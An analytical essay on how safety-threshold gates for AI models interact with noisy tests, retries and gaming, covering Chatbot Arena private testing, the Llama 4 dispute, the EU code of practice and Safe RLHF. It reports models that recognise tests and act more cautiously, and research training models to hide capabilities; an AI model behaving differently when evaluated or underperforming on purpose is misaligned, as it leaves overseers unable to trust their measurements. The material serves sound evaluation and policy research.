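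The size of the buffer depends on the length of the test. The next table shows the true safety a model needs for a 95% chance of scoring at least 95%, and how much less helpful that makes it than a model at the cutoff.

| Test questions | True safety needed (%) | Buffer (points) | Helpfulness given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 96.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 95.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

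So a more precise test leads careful developers to release models closer to the safety threshold. A regulator who replaces a 100-question test with a 10,000-question test will rarely pass an unsafe model by mistake, but a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing can lower its model's safety by two points. Anyone who judged the change by the average safety of released models might conclude that it had made things worse.

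A 95% chance of passing is an arbitrary target. To find the best buffer, let P(s) be the chance that a model with true safety s passes, and let V be the value of releasing a model with helpfulness h(s). A developer who gets nothing for failing maximises P(s) × V. At the best s, one more bit of safety raises the chance of passing by the same percentage as it lowers the value of the model. If value is proportional to helpfulness, the condition is

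P′(s)/P(s) = −h′(s)/h(s).

The safety test's standard error is roughly 0.65 points if it has 1,000 questions and the model's true safety is between 95% and 96%. With that much error, a developer whose model is right at the 95% cutoff should clearly add safety. Going from 95% to 95.1% raises the chance of passing from 50% to 56% and lowers helpfulness by only about 0.3%. At about 96.5%, the chance of passing is already 99%, so more safety isn't worth the lost helpfulness.

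When small differences in helpfulness decide who gets the customers, a model's value rises faster than its helpfulness. If value is proportional to the tenth power of helpfulness, a model that is 1% more helpful is worth about 10% more. The best level of safety is then about 95.8%, and the developer accepts an 11% chance of failing. The best buffer would not fall to zero until the power reached roughly 46.

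A developer who keeps a buffer also protects the public from regressional Goodhart. If every developer knew its model's true safety and aimed for 96.5%, no unsafe model would pass, however noisy the test. The worrying developers are those who don't know their model's true safety and those who would lose little by failing the test.

### Retries

Some developers can retake the test if they fail. A model with a true safety of 94% scores 95% or more on a 1,000-question test about 10% of the time. Over ten tests with new questions each time, it passes at least once about 65% of the time. A model at 93% passes a single test only about 0.6% of the time and at least one of ten only about 6% of the time. Retries therefore lower the effective cutoff by only about one percentage point.

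A developer can also get the benefit of retries without formally requesting a retry. It might save ten versions of a model during the last days of training, test them all, and release the most helpful one that passes. If the versions are about equally safe, testing all ten is like giving one model ten attempts at the same test.

If retrying the test carries no penalty, the best buffer can be negative. The table below gives the true safety level a developer would choose on the frontier from the earlier example.

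| Test | Value proportional to helpfulness | Value proportional to its tenth power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one try | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 questions, one try | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 questions, ten free tries | 94.9% | 94.6% |

With ten tries, even the developer with the weaker incentive releases a model slightly below the cutoff, because a model at 94.9% is almost certain to pass at least once. Noise now leads developers to release models less safe than the cutoff, whereas before it led them to keep surplus safety.

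This problem has two simple statistical solutions. The tester can combine all ten results into one 10,000-question test, which a model at 94% has almost no chance of passing. Alternatively, the tester can raise the pass mark for each test. With a pass mark of about 96.8%, a model with a true safety of 95% has at most about a 5% chance of passing at least one of up to ten tests. Both methods require the tester to know about every attempt, including the developer's private ones.

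### Which score takes the pressure

So far the errors have had the same spread at every score. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure to extreme values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. A simple approximation fitted to ordinary cases may become inaccurate outside them, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

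A gate limits this kind of failure on the safety score. Developers have no reason to push the score past the cutoff plus their buffer, so scores stay in a range that testers know well. A rule that rewarded every extra point could push models towards 100%, as the weighted score did in the earlier example after the training method improved. Near 100%, the easiest way to gain the last point might be to refuse anything that resembles a test question. This advantage of gates partly offsets the surplus safety they lose.

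The helpfulness score has no such protection, because developers compete to make it as high as possible. Even ordinary noise then inflates the top score considerably. Suppose ten models are equally helpful, with a true score of 75, and the helpfulness test has a standard error of 1 point. The top model will score about 76.5 on average, and with a hundred models it will score about 77.5. If developers can raise the score by flattering the raters, the gap between measured and true helpfulness could be much larger. A developer who gives up a point of safety for two points of measured helpfulness may therefore lose real safety for a gain that is partly due to noise or flattery.

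*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure of user satisfaction underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. But the algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction, about 61,100, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction among the candidates was about 56,500. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration, not as proof that real systems behave the same way.

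The gate's protection is also limited because a model with a familiar safety score can still be unfamiliar in other ways. A developer who pursues helpfulness hard enough may produce a model unlike any that the testers have studied, perhaps one that works on its own for days. This model could score an ordinary 95% on a test made for chatbots, yet its actual safety could be quite different from that of earlier models with the same score.

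### How much depends on rare, large errors

How common very large errors are largely determines whether strong selection is harmful or merely wasteful. Errors many times the usual size are extremely rare in a normal distribution but fairly common in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies this question for errors that don't depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls only very slowly as selection gets stricter. In the population of models above, the correlation between measured and true safety is 0.82 overall, 0.65 among the half with the highest scores, and about 0.41 among the top 1%.

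With heavy-tailed errors, strict selection can be worse than mild selection. In one of the paper's cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the threshold on the measure rises, the average goal value of the passing options rises at first, then falls sharply until it is no better than with no selection. The paper estimates that, with errors like these, keeping less than about the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

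A broken test might produce errors of this kind, though the random choice of test questions doesn't. Suppose that 2% of models were accidentally trained on the test questions and score 99% whatever their true safety, while the rest follow the distribution above. With a cutoff of 95%, the models trained on the questions make up about 4% of those that pass, and the average true safety of all passing models is 95.6%. Raising the cutoff to 97% raises that average to 96.2%. Raising it to 98% lowers the average back to 95.6%, because nearly all the other models now fail and about three quarters of those that pass were trained on the questions.

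A regulator who suspects such errors should therefore be careful about raising the cutoff to compensate. Finding out which models have seen the test questions would help more.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes the size of the effect but not its direction. The correlation between measure and goal still tends to zero as selection gets stronger, yet the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

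In their heavy-tailed example, the goal can't fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. As the threshold rises, the options that pass increasingly have huge errors, so the average value of the goal falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in their setup a lighter tail makes an error of a given large size a stronger sign of a low goal. The example shows that dependence between the goal and the error can matter a great deal, but one constructed example can't show that it usually does.

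All these results apply as selection becomes extreme. A safety gate with a moderate cutoff doesn't select that hard on the safety score, which is another reason to expect the worst errors in the helpfulness ranking. The exception is when a safety test badly overrates a few dangerous models. Those models pass at any cutoff, and if they are dangerous because they comply with every request, they probably also rank high on helpfulness.

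### Gating on a confidence bound

The standard remedy for noise is to require good evidence that a model's true safety is above the line, rather than only a score above it. The tester calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that exceeds the model's true safety in only 5% of tests, and passes the model if this bound is at least 95%. Developers can use the same idea in training. For example, the HC-RLHF method uses a bound on a model's expected harm.

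With a test error of 0.7, the bound is about 1.15 points below the score, so a model has to score at least 96.15% to pass. In the population above, this cuts the share of passing models that are truly below 95% from 19% to about 3%. If ten developers draw models at random and customers choose the most helpful one that passes, the chance that the winner is truly below 95% falls from 64% to about 5%.

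The bound also excludes many safe models. A model with a true safety of 96%, one percentage point above the line, fails about 58% of the time. Its developer can respond by making the model safer or by paying for a longer test.

Developers who make their models safer raise safety by about one percentage point. With an error of 0.65, the developer's best level of safety rises from 96.5% to 97.6% if value is proportional to helpfulness, and from 95.8% to 96.8% if value is proportional to the tenth power of helpfulness. The public gets safer models, but the developer faces the same choice as before with a higher cutoff. It keeps about the same buffer above that cutoff and gains nothing by making the model safer still. A regulator could have achieved almost the same result by announcing a cutoff of 96.1% on the raw score.

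A longer test removes much of this gain. With 10,000 questions, the bound is only about a third of a point below the score, and a developer whose value is proportional to helpfulness would choose about 95.9%. This is a sensible reward for better evidence and gives developers a reason to support thorough testing. But it also means a confidence bound protects surplus safety only while the test is imprecise.

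### Correcting the score for luck

Statisticians often correct for regression to the mean by shrinkage, which moves each score towards the population average. In the example, a model that scores 97% would get a corrected score of 96.3%. The correction removes the average gap between passing models' scores and their true safety, so it helps people estimate how much risk the released models pose.

Shrinkage helps the gate much less, because it moves every score towards the same average and keeps the models in the same order. If the average and the cutoff are both 95%, exactly the same models pass. If the average were 93%, a model would need a raw score of about 96% to pass, and if it were 97%, a raw score of 94% would be enough. Shrinkage therefore changes the raw score needed to pass by an amount that depends on how safe other developers' models are.

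The correction for noise can even undermine itself once developers respond to the gate. Suppose they all keep a small buffer, so that true safety averages 95.5% with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Differences between scores are then mostly noise, and the proper correction moves each score about 84% of the way toward the average. A model that scored 92.3% would have a corrected score of 95%, because the tester would assume it was about as safe as the others. Developers would soon notice that they no longer needed a buffer and drop it, making that assumption false.

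Testing the winner again with new questions is a simpler way to remove the effect of luck. The second score isn't biased by the first selection, and a model at 94.5% has only about a 6% chance of passing both tests. But a developer who expects two tests will treat them as one harder test and choose a buffer accordingly.

### The European Union's required safety margin

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with systemic risks such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Companies that sign it must define criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability. They must apply these criteria with a safety margin and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

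The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to account for three sources of uncertainty, but it doesn't set a number. The risk itself may change after the assessment, for instance because the model becomes more capable. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. Users may also get around the safeguards.

This is much broader than a confidence bound. Adding test questions reduces sampling noise but not uncertainty about what users will manage to do with the model next year. A margin that covers this uncertainty should therefore remain even when the test is very long, whereas a purely statistical buffer would shrink almost to nothing. In this respect, the code's approach is better than a formula based on the number of test questions.

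According to the code in *AI Act Documents*, a company can skip some requirements if its model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process, but the comparison must include a margin wide enough to cover measurement error. The code's glossary lists large enough samples and statistical power (a good chance of detecting a real effect) among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

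A required margin still leaves the incentive in place. If the criterion is 95% and the margin is one point, developers need a score of 96% to pass.

Companies also have some control over where the line is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. A company that expects to need a wide margin could still choose a more lenient criterion at the start, which would cancel out the margin. Having to justify the criterion in writing makes this harder but not impossible.

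Under the code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Repeating it is reasonable because the model has changed. But if the new safeguards have little effect, the second assessment is mostly another attempt at the same noisy test. The provision sets no limit on the number of rounds.

The reporting requirement may be the most promising part. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and details the safety margins it used. The AI Office could use these reports to see whether margins were shrinking from one release to the next. Customers will usually see less, because companies have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Few customers could therefore use safety margins to choose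 between two models that had both passed.

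## Safety tests that can be gamed and adversarial Goodhart

The test errors considered so far were accidental. A developer can also create errors in its own favour, for example by training a model to refuse the questions on a safety test but not similar requests from users. The model's score then rises more than its safety does.

### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the law, the regulator's measure equals its goal plus an error, X. An agent with a different goal who knows this selects options for which its own goal multiplied by X is high. With a safety gate, a developer who wants a helpful model might train many candidates and keep those that are very helpful and whose test scores happen to overstate their safety.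 Across all candidates, helpfulness can be uncorrelated with helpfulness multiplied by X. Among the candidates that pass, the two are positively correlated because a high X makes passing more likely, so the regulator's selection serves the developer's goal.

The cobra effect takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator's incentive causes the problem by giving people a new reason to change something that affects the measure. A safety gate similarly gives developers a reason they didn't have before to train a model on the typical wording of test questions, which can raise its score without making it safer.

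Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by selecting strongly on the measure, without tampering with anything. This selection makes regressional or extremal errors worse. A developer who tests fifty versions of a model and submits the one with the highest safety score does this, even if they never train on the test.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post about the earlier essay behind Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful. Its author later accepts the category but still wants to divide it, for instance into incentives with the wrong overall optimum and incentives that mislead people only locally, such as a tax rate that jumps at a certain income. Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged the adversarial cases needed more work. He added that failures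 involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The criticism matters in practice because different kinds of gaming need different remedies. Hiding the test questions stops a developer from training on them, but not from submitting fifty versions. A broad category could also include drift to the margin, since a gate that doesn't reward surplus safety is a flawed incentive too. That would blur the difference between a developer who trades away real safety above the cutoff and one who fakes safety to reach it.

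### What gaming does to true safety

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI testing, separates a firm's investment in genuine quality from its investment in optimising for a particular benchmark. We can divide measured safety in the same way, into s + a, where s is true safety and a is the gain specific to the test. A developer passes the gate if s + a meets the threshold τ. If helpfulness falls as safety rises, the developer chooses the lowest true safety that passes, s = τ − a.

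On the frontier from the earlier example, h(s) = 80 − 0.2(s − 90)², a developer who can't game the test chooses 95% safety and has a helpfulness of 75. A developer who can gain two points on the test at no loss of helpfulness chooses 93% safety and has a helpfulness of 78.2. Both models score 95% on the test, and the less safe one ranks first. Helpfulness peaks at 90% safety, so being able to gain more than five points on the test wouldn't lower safety further.

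Gaming a safety test usually takes some effort. Suppose the effort needed to gain each point is equivalent to losing one point of helpfulness. The developer then lowers true safety to 92.5%, below which the added helpfulness would no longer justify the extra gaming, and games the test for the 2.5 points needed to reach the 95% cutoff. If a regulator raised the cutoff to 97%, the developer would keep true safety at 92.5% and game the test by 4.5 points. Raising the cutoff works better if each additional point is harder to game than the last. For example, if gaming the test by *a* points takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2*a*² points of helpfulness, the same increase raises true safety from 92.5% to 93.5%, and gaming makes up the other point.

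Better safety methods can reduce gaming. On the improved frontier, h(s) = 80 − 0.1(s − 90)², lowering safety slightly from 95% adds only one point of helpfulness per point of safety lost. A developer who loses one point of helpfulness for each point of gaming therefore gains nothing by gaming, and the model's true safety rises from 92.5% to 95%. With an exact test, the same improvement made models more helpful but no safer.

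A larger test does not help, because it measures the inflated score more precisely. It can make things worse, because developers need a smaller buffer. A developer with a two-point gain who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true safety of 94.0% on a 1,000-question test but only 93.3% on a 10,000-question test.

The table compares gaming with the two effects in the previous sections.

| | Trading away surplus, with an exact test | Regressional selection | Adversarial gaming |
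|---|---|---|---|
| Does true safety stop at the cutoff? | Yes | No, some models below it pass by luck | No, it falls below by up to the size of the gain |
| Larger test | No change | Smaller errors | The gain remains |
| Fresh test | Same score | The average score of models that passed falls | The gain disappears if the developer couldn't prepare for the new questions |
| More candidates | The winner stays at the cutoff | A lucky winner becomes more likely | The developer has more chances to find a model that the test overrates |

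Developers with a binding gate would still stop at the cutoff if a regulator eliminated gaming completely, because trading away surplus safety does not depend on flawed measurement.

A fresh test also has to be fairly long to expose gaming. If a model with a true safety of 93% scores 95% on 1,000 old questions, its expected score on 1,000 new ones is two points lower, but the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the drop could still be bad luck. With 10,000 questions in each test, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and luck can't plausibly explain the drop.

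### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented gaming of AI evaluations concerns helpfulness, the second step of the rule. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

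They also tried the method themselves. They submitted the same model twice, as if it were two models, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 versions.

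LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, and that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company could test privately, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Many of the critics work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

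LMArena is right that new votes remove luck. The gap between the two scores for the identical model is little more than noise, so choosing the higher score is regressional selection. But new votes don't remove a gain that comes from appealing to the tastes of Chatbot Arena voters, because the new voters share those tastes. Singh and colleagues tested this by raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't establish how large the gain would be on the leaderboard itself.

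The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's initial response missed the main point. If companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best result, they have a reason to game the leaderboard however small the average gain is.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

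LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and LMArena changed its policies. AiNews reported that when LMArena scored the released version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

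Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. It had also labelled the model "Experimental", and no rule specifically forbade customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. So the dispute was arguably about disclosure rather than a breach of the rules.

The same substitution would defeat a safety gate. A developer could submit a cautious version to the safety test and release a more helpful one, and no analysis of the cautious version's answers would reveal the switch. The tester has to check that users get the model it tested.

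### How common is gaming of safety tests?

The evidence on safety tests is thinner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts for harmful content. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, a 57-point gap that chance can't explain. The paper suggests that the model may have seen the published prompts in training. But the published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their harmful purpose in a plausible context. That difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap without any gaming.

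Developers rarely publish the information that would settle such cases. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, cites a finding that only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the test data. It also describes experiments in which researchers trained models to hide particular capabilities or to reach chosen capability scores. A developer with that much control over scores could aim for a cutoff quite precisely.

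Some evidence also points against widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with estimates from ten that they hadn't. If companies trained for the benchmarks they report, their models should look more capable on those nine, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison could have missed a small effect, and the benchmarks measured capability rather than safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that every published score is inflated.

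### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously during tests, it will seem safer than it is, even if its developer never intended this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from the same company generally did better. A model that can tell the difference may still behave the same way in both settings. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was under evaluation.

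### Pooling at a rewarded score

*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models how the information in a score changes when people can pay to raise it. Each seller on an online platform is of high or low quality and has a rating that it would get from honest reviews alone. Sellers can buy fake reviews to display a higher rating, some more cheaply than others. The platform rewards every seller whose displayed rating reaches a threshold.

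In a numerical example, half the sellers are high quality, ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0, and sellers receive a badge at 4.8. With honest ratings, 14.5% of sellers would display 4.7 and 17.5% would display 4.8. With the badge, only 0.0017% display 4.7 and 42.3% display 4.8, because almost every seller just below the threshold pays to cross it, as do many further down. The share of high-quality sellers at 4.8 falls from 71% with honest ratings to 32%, which is lower than the 52% share among the few sellers left at 4.7.

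Buyers in the model know this and discount the badge accordingly, but they can't tell apart sellers with the same rating. Similarly, a regulator that knew developers gamed a safety test could estimate the average true safety of AI models that score 95%, but it couldn't tell which of them were safe.

The example also makes bunching harder to interpret. Developers who trade away surplus safety approach the cutoff from above, while those who game the test or make real improvements in order to pass approach it from below. Nguyen warns that a histogram of ratings can't distinguish manipulation from genuine improvement, so researchers also need a separate measure of quality and, ideally, a change in the reward. For a safety gate, they could give models a fresh test before and after the cutoff changes.

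Nguyen proposes giving sellers visibility in proportion to a weight that rises with the estimated quality behind their rating, instead of rewarding the rating itself. In the model, higher ratings then always indicate better sellers. But the platform needs a good estimate of quality, such as one based on audits. An AI regulator with an equally good estimate of true safety could apply its gate to that estimate instead.

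### Hidden questions

The obvious defence is to keep the test questions secret. Developers can't train on questions they don't know, so secrecy should remove much of the gain from gaming the test and bring true safety back up to the cutoff.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Hiding the benchmarks' questions and the weights they gave to different abilities narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. Secrecy didn't stop the simulated developers from learning what a benchmark rewarded, because they revised their beliefs about its weights whenever a score surprised them. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

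Keeping test questions secret also does little to stop models from recognising tests, because a secret question can still look like a test question. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which a well-designed evaluation is one the AI system can't tell apart from actual use. Testers could get closer to this by using real user requests, if privacy rules allow it.

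Some questions are also harder to game than others. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) proposes weighting benchmark questions partly by whether working to improve on them produces social value. A safety test built this way would give more weight to questions where the easiest way to raise the score is to make the model safer.

### New questions

Testers can also replace the questions regularly. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote an older safety benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions. On the new version, safety scores in English fell by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly.

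These drops don't show how much gaming there was, because the new prompts were also more realistic and some claimed to come from an authority. Refreshing a test therefore creates a problem for a gate, because an honest developer at 95% fails if the new questions are harder, and a less safe model passes if they are easier. The tester can reduce this problem by giving both the old and new questions to some models whose developers could not have prepared for either.

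Any remaining uncertainty about difficulty gives developers a reason to keep a buffer. If changes in difficulty shift scores with a standard deviation of two points, a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing a 1,000-question test needs a true safety of about 98.4%, compared with 96.0% if difficulty stayed the same.

### Secret and random cutoffs

A regulator could keep the cutoff secret or draw it at random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the example of judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books become easier to buy, the judge must keep raising the required number, until it exceeds what a study can hold. Safety scores similarly cannot exceed 100%. A random rule can still work if each extra book raises the chance of acceptance so little that it isn't worth buying.

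This would be impractical for a safety gate when gaming sacrifices little helpfulness. Suppose that passing is worth 75 points of helpfulness and that gaming the test for one more point sacrifices one point of helpfulness. Gaming would stop being worthwhile only if each point on the test raised the chance of passing by at most about 1.3 percentage points. A model that scored 90% would then be at most 12 percentage points less likely to pass than one that scored 99%.

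Narrowing the range of possible cutoffs does more to prevent drift than to prevent gaming. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 93% and 97%, each extra point within that range raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points, so developers aim for a score of 97%. A developer who can't game the test makes its model 97% safe, with an average surplus of two points over the cutoff. But a developer who loses only one point of helpfulness for each point gained by gaming still chooses a true safety of 92.5% and gets the other 4.5 points by gaming the test.

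A developer may be able to work out a secret cutoff if it stays fixed, because each pass or fail shows whether the cutoff is above or below the model's score. With a long test, a developer who can aim for chosen scores could narrow the cutoff's possible range from four points to a quarter of a point in four attempts. Drawing a new random cutoff for each attempt prevents this, but two equally safe models can then receive different verdicts. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that random rules can be harder to game, and warns that existing regulations may restrict their use.

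### Limits on submissions

Limiting attempts reduces both how much developers can gain from lucky retries and what they can learn about a hidden test. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time per company. That limit would still let a company test many versions over a year, so publishing every score probably matters more.

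LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel before a release, LMArena will mark the score as provisional until the released model has received another 2,000 votes. The equivalent for a safety gate would be a provisional pass, followed by a second test of the released model on new questions. The second test would catch a model that passed by luck, but a model that recognises tests could pass again.

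A limit on submissions works only if the questions are hidden, because a developer can run a public test on its own computers as often as it likes and submit only once.

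## Training experiments with a safety threshold

Researchers can observe an algorithm trading safety for helpfulness in training experiments, because they set the safety threshold, know what the algorithm maximises, and can record both scores throughout training. If the derivation is right, a model trained for helpfulness under a binding safety threshold should only just meet that threshold when training ends.

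Most published experiments test whether training with a safety limit makes a model safer than training without one. Few report how far inside the limit the model ended up, so much of the evidence about drift is indirect.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. In the standard method, people repeatedly choose between two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score highly on the reward model. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers label each response safe or harmful after considering 14 kinds of harm, then rank the two responses in each pair, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness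 rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost and places the boundary between safe and harmful at zero.

Ideally, no response would ever cost more than zero. That is hard to guarantee, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. They require

J_C = average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. With d = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. The change turns a gate on single responses into a gate on an average, with the weakness that averages have. If nine responses in ten cost −5 and the tenth costs 15, the average is exactly −3 and the model passes.

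The algorithm maximises reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ is a running estimate of the shadow price, and the algorithm updates it as training goes on:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × J_C,

where α controls the speed. If the average cost exceeds the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises. If there is slack, λ falls. With the settings from the second round of training (α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 0.5), an average cost two units over the limit raises λ to 0.52, and one two units under it lowers λ to 0.48.

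This update trades away surplus safety automatically. On the frontier from the earlier example, with a cutoff of 95%, a λ of 3 leads to 97.5% safety. Because this is above the cutoff, the update lowers λ, and safety falls until λ is 2 and safety is 95%. λ stops moving only when the model is exactly at the limit, or when λ has fallen almost to zero because the limit doesn't bind. So a Safe RLHF run that converges under a binding limit has no surplus left, and observing this would mainly confirm that the algorithm works as intended.

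Real training runs may stop before they get that far. The size of each update depends on λ itself, so λ falls more and more slowly. At a constant slack of two units, it needs about 225 updates to go from 0.5 to 0.05. A model can therefore keep some surplus safety because training ended early.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts, according to crowdworkers. They trained it for three rounds, with new reward and cost models in each. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful responses and added them to the training set. After the third round, 2.45% of responses were harmful. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

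Helpfulness and safety improved together, so there is no sign of an overall trade-off between them. This is unsurprising because Alpaca started below the safety threshold and well inside the frontier, with room to improve on both. Drift is a loss of safety beyond what the threshold requires, and Alpaca had no such surplus at the start.

The third round comes closest to testing the prediction. The model was already safe enough by then, and Dai and colleagues observed that training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it. Its responses moved towards higher reward, and most stayed harmless. A gate followed by a helpfulness ranking should have the same effect once a model passes the gate.

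It is less clear how close the model was to its limit. Dai and colleagues plotted cost and λ over time only for the first round, in which λ fell once the model satisfied the constraint. They gave no final average cost for any round. They tightened the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two, and changing the limit would normally provide the best evidence available. But they also changed the cost model, the prompts and several training settings between rounds, and a cost of −3 may mean different things under different cost models.

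Some individual responses do look like answers from near the boundary. When researchers asked the first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer, described which weapons would suit which attacker, and then declined again. The third-round model refused the same question without giving that advice. Dai and colleagues see partly harmful refusals like the first-round model's as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and less harmful.

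The Safe RLHF paper also reports training models with a fixed weight on cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. This is puzzling if the frontier is fixed, because a constant weight equal to Safe RLHF's final λ should then lead to the same model. Perhaps the best weight lay between the ones tested. Or changing λ during training may produce models that no constant weight can, in which case part of Safe RLHF's advantage is a better frontier.

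### Llama 2's switch

Meta's Llama 2, also from 2023, used a switch instead of a multiplier. A response's reward was its safety score if that score was below a cutoff, and its helpfulness score otherwise. For prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, the reward was always the safety score.

On ordinary prompts, this design is a safety gate followed by a helpfulness ranking, applied one response at a time. A response that cleared the cutoff got no extra reward for being safer still, so the prediction applies directly. On tagged prompts, where harm was most likely, every increase in safety raised the reward, even past the cutoff. This division seems sensible, although it depends on tagging the right prompts.

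Someone also has to choose the cutoff and put the two scores on comparable scales. Dai and colleagues list Llama 2 among the methods that need this manual adjustment, whereas Safe RLHF balances the two automatically once someone has set the limit.

### A pessimistic limit and a final test

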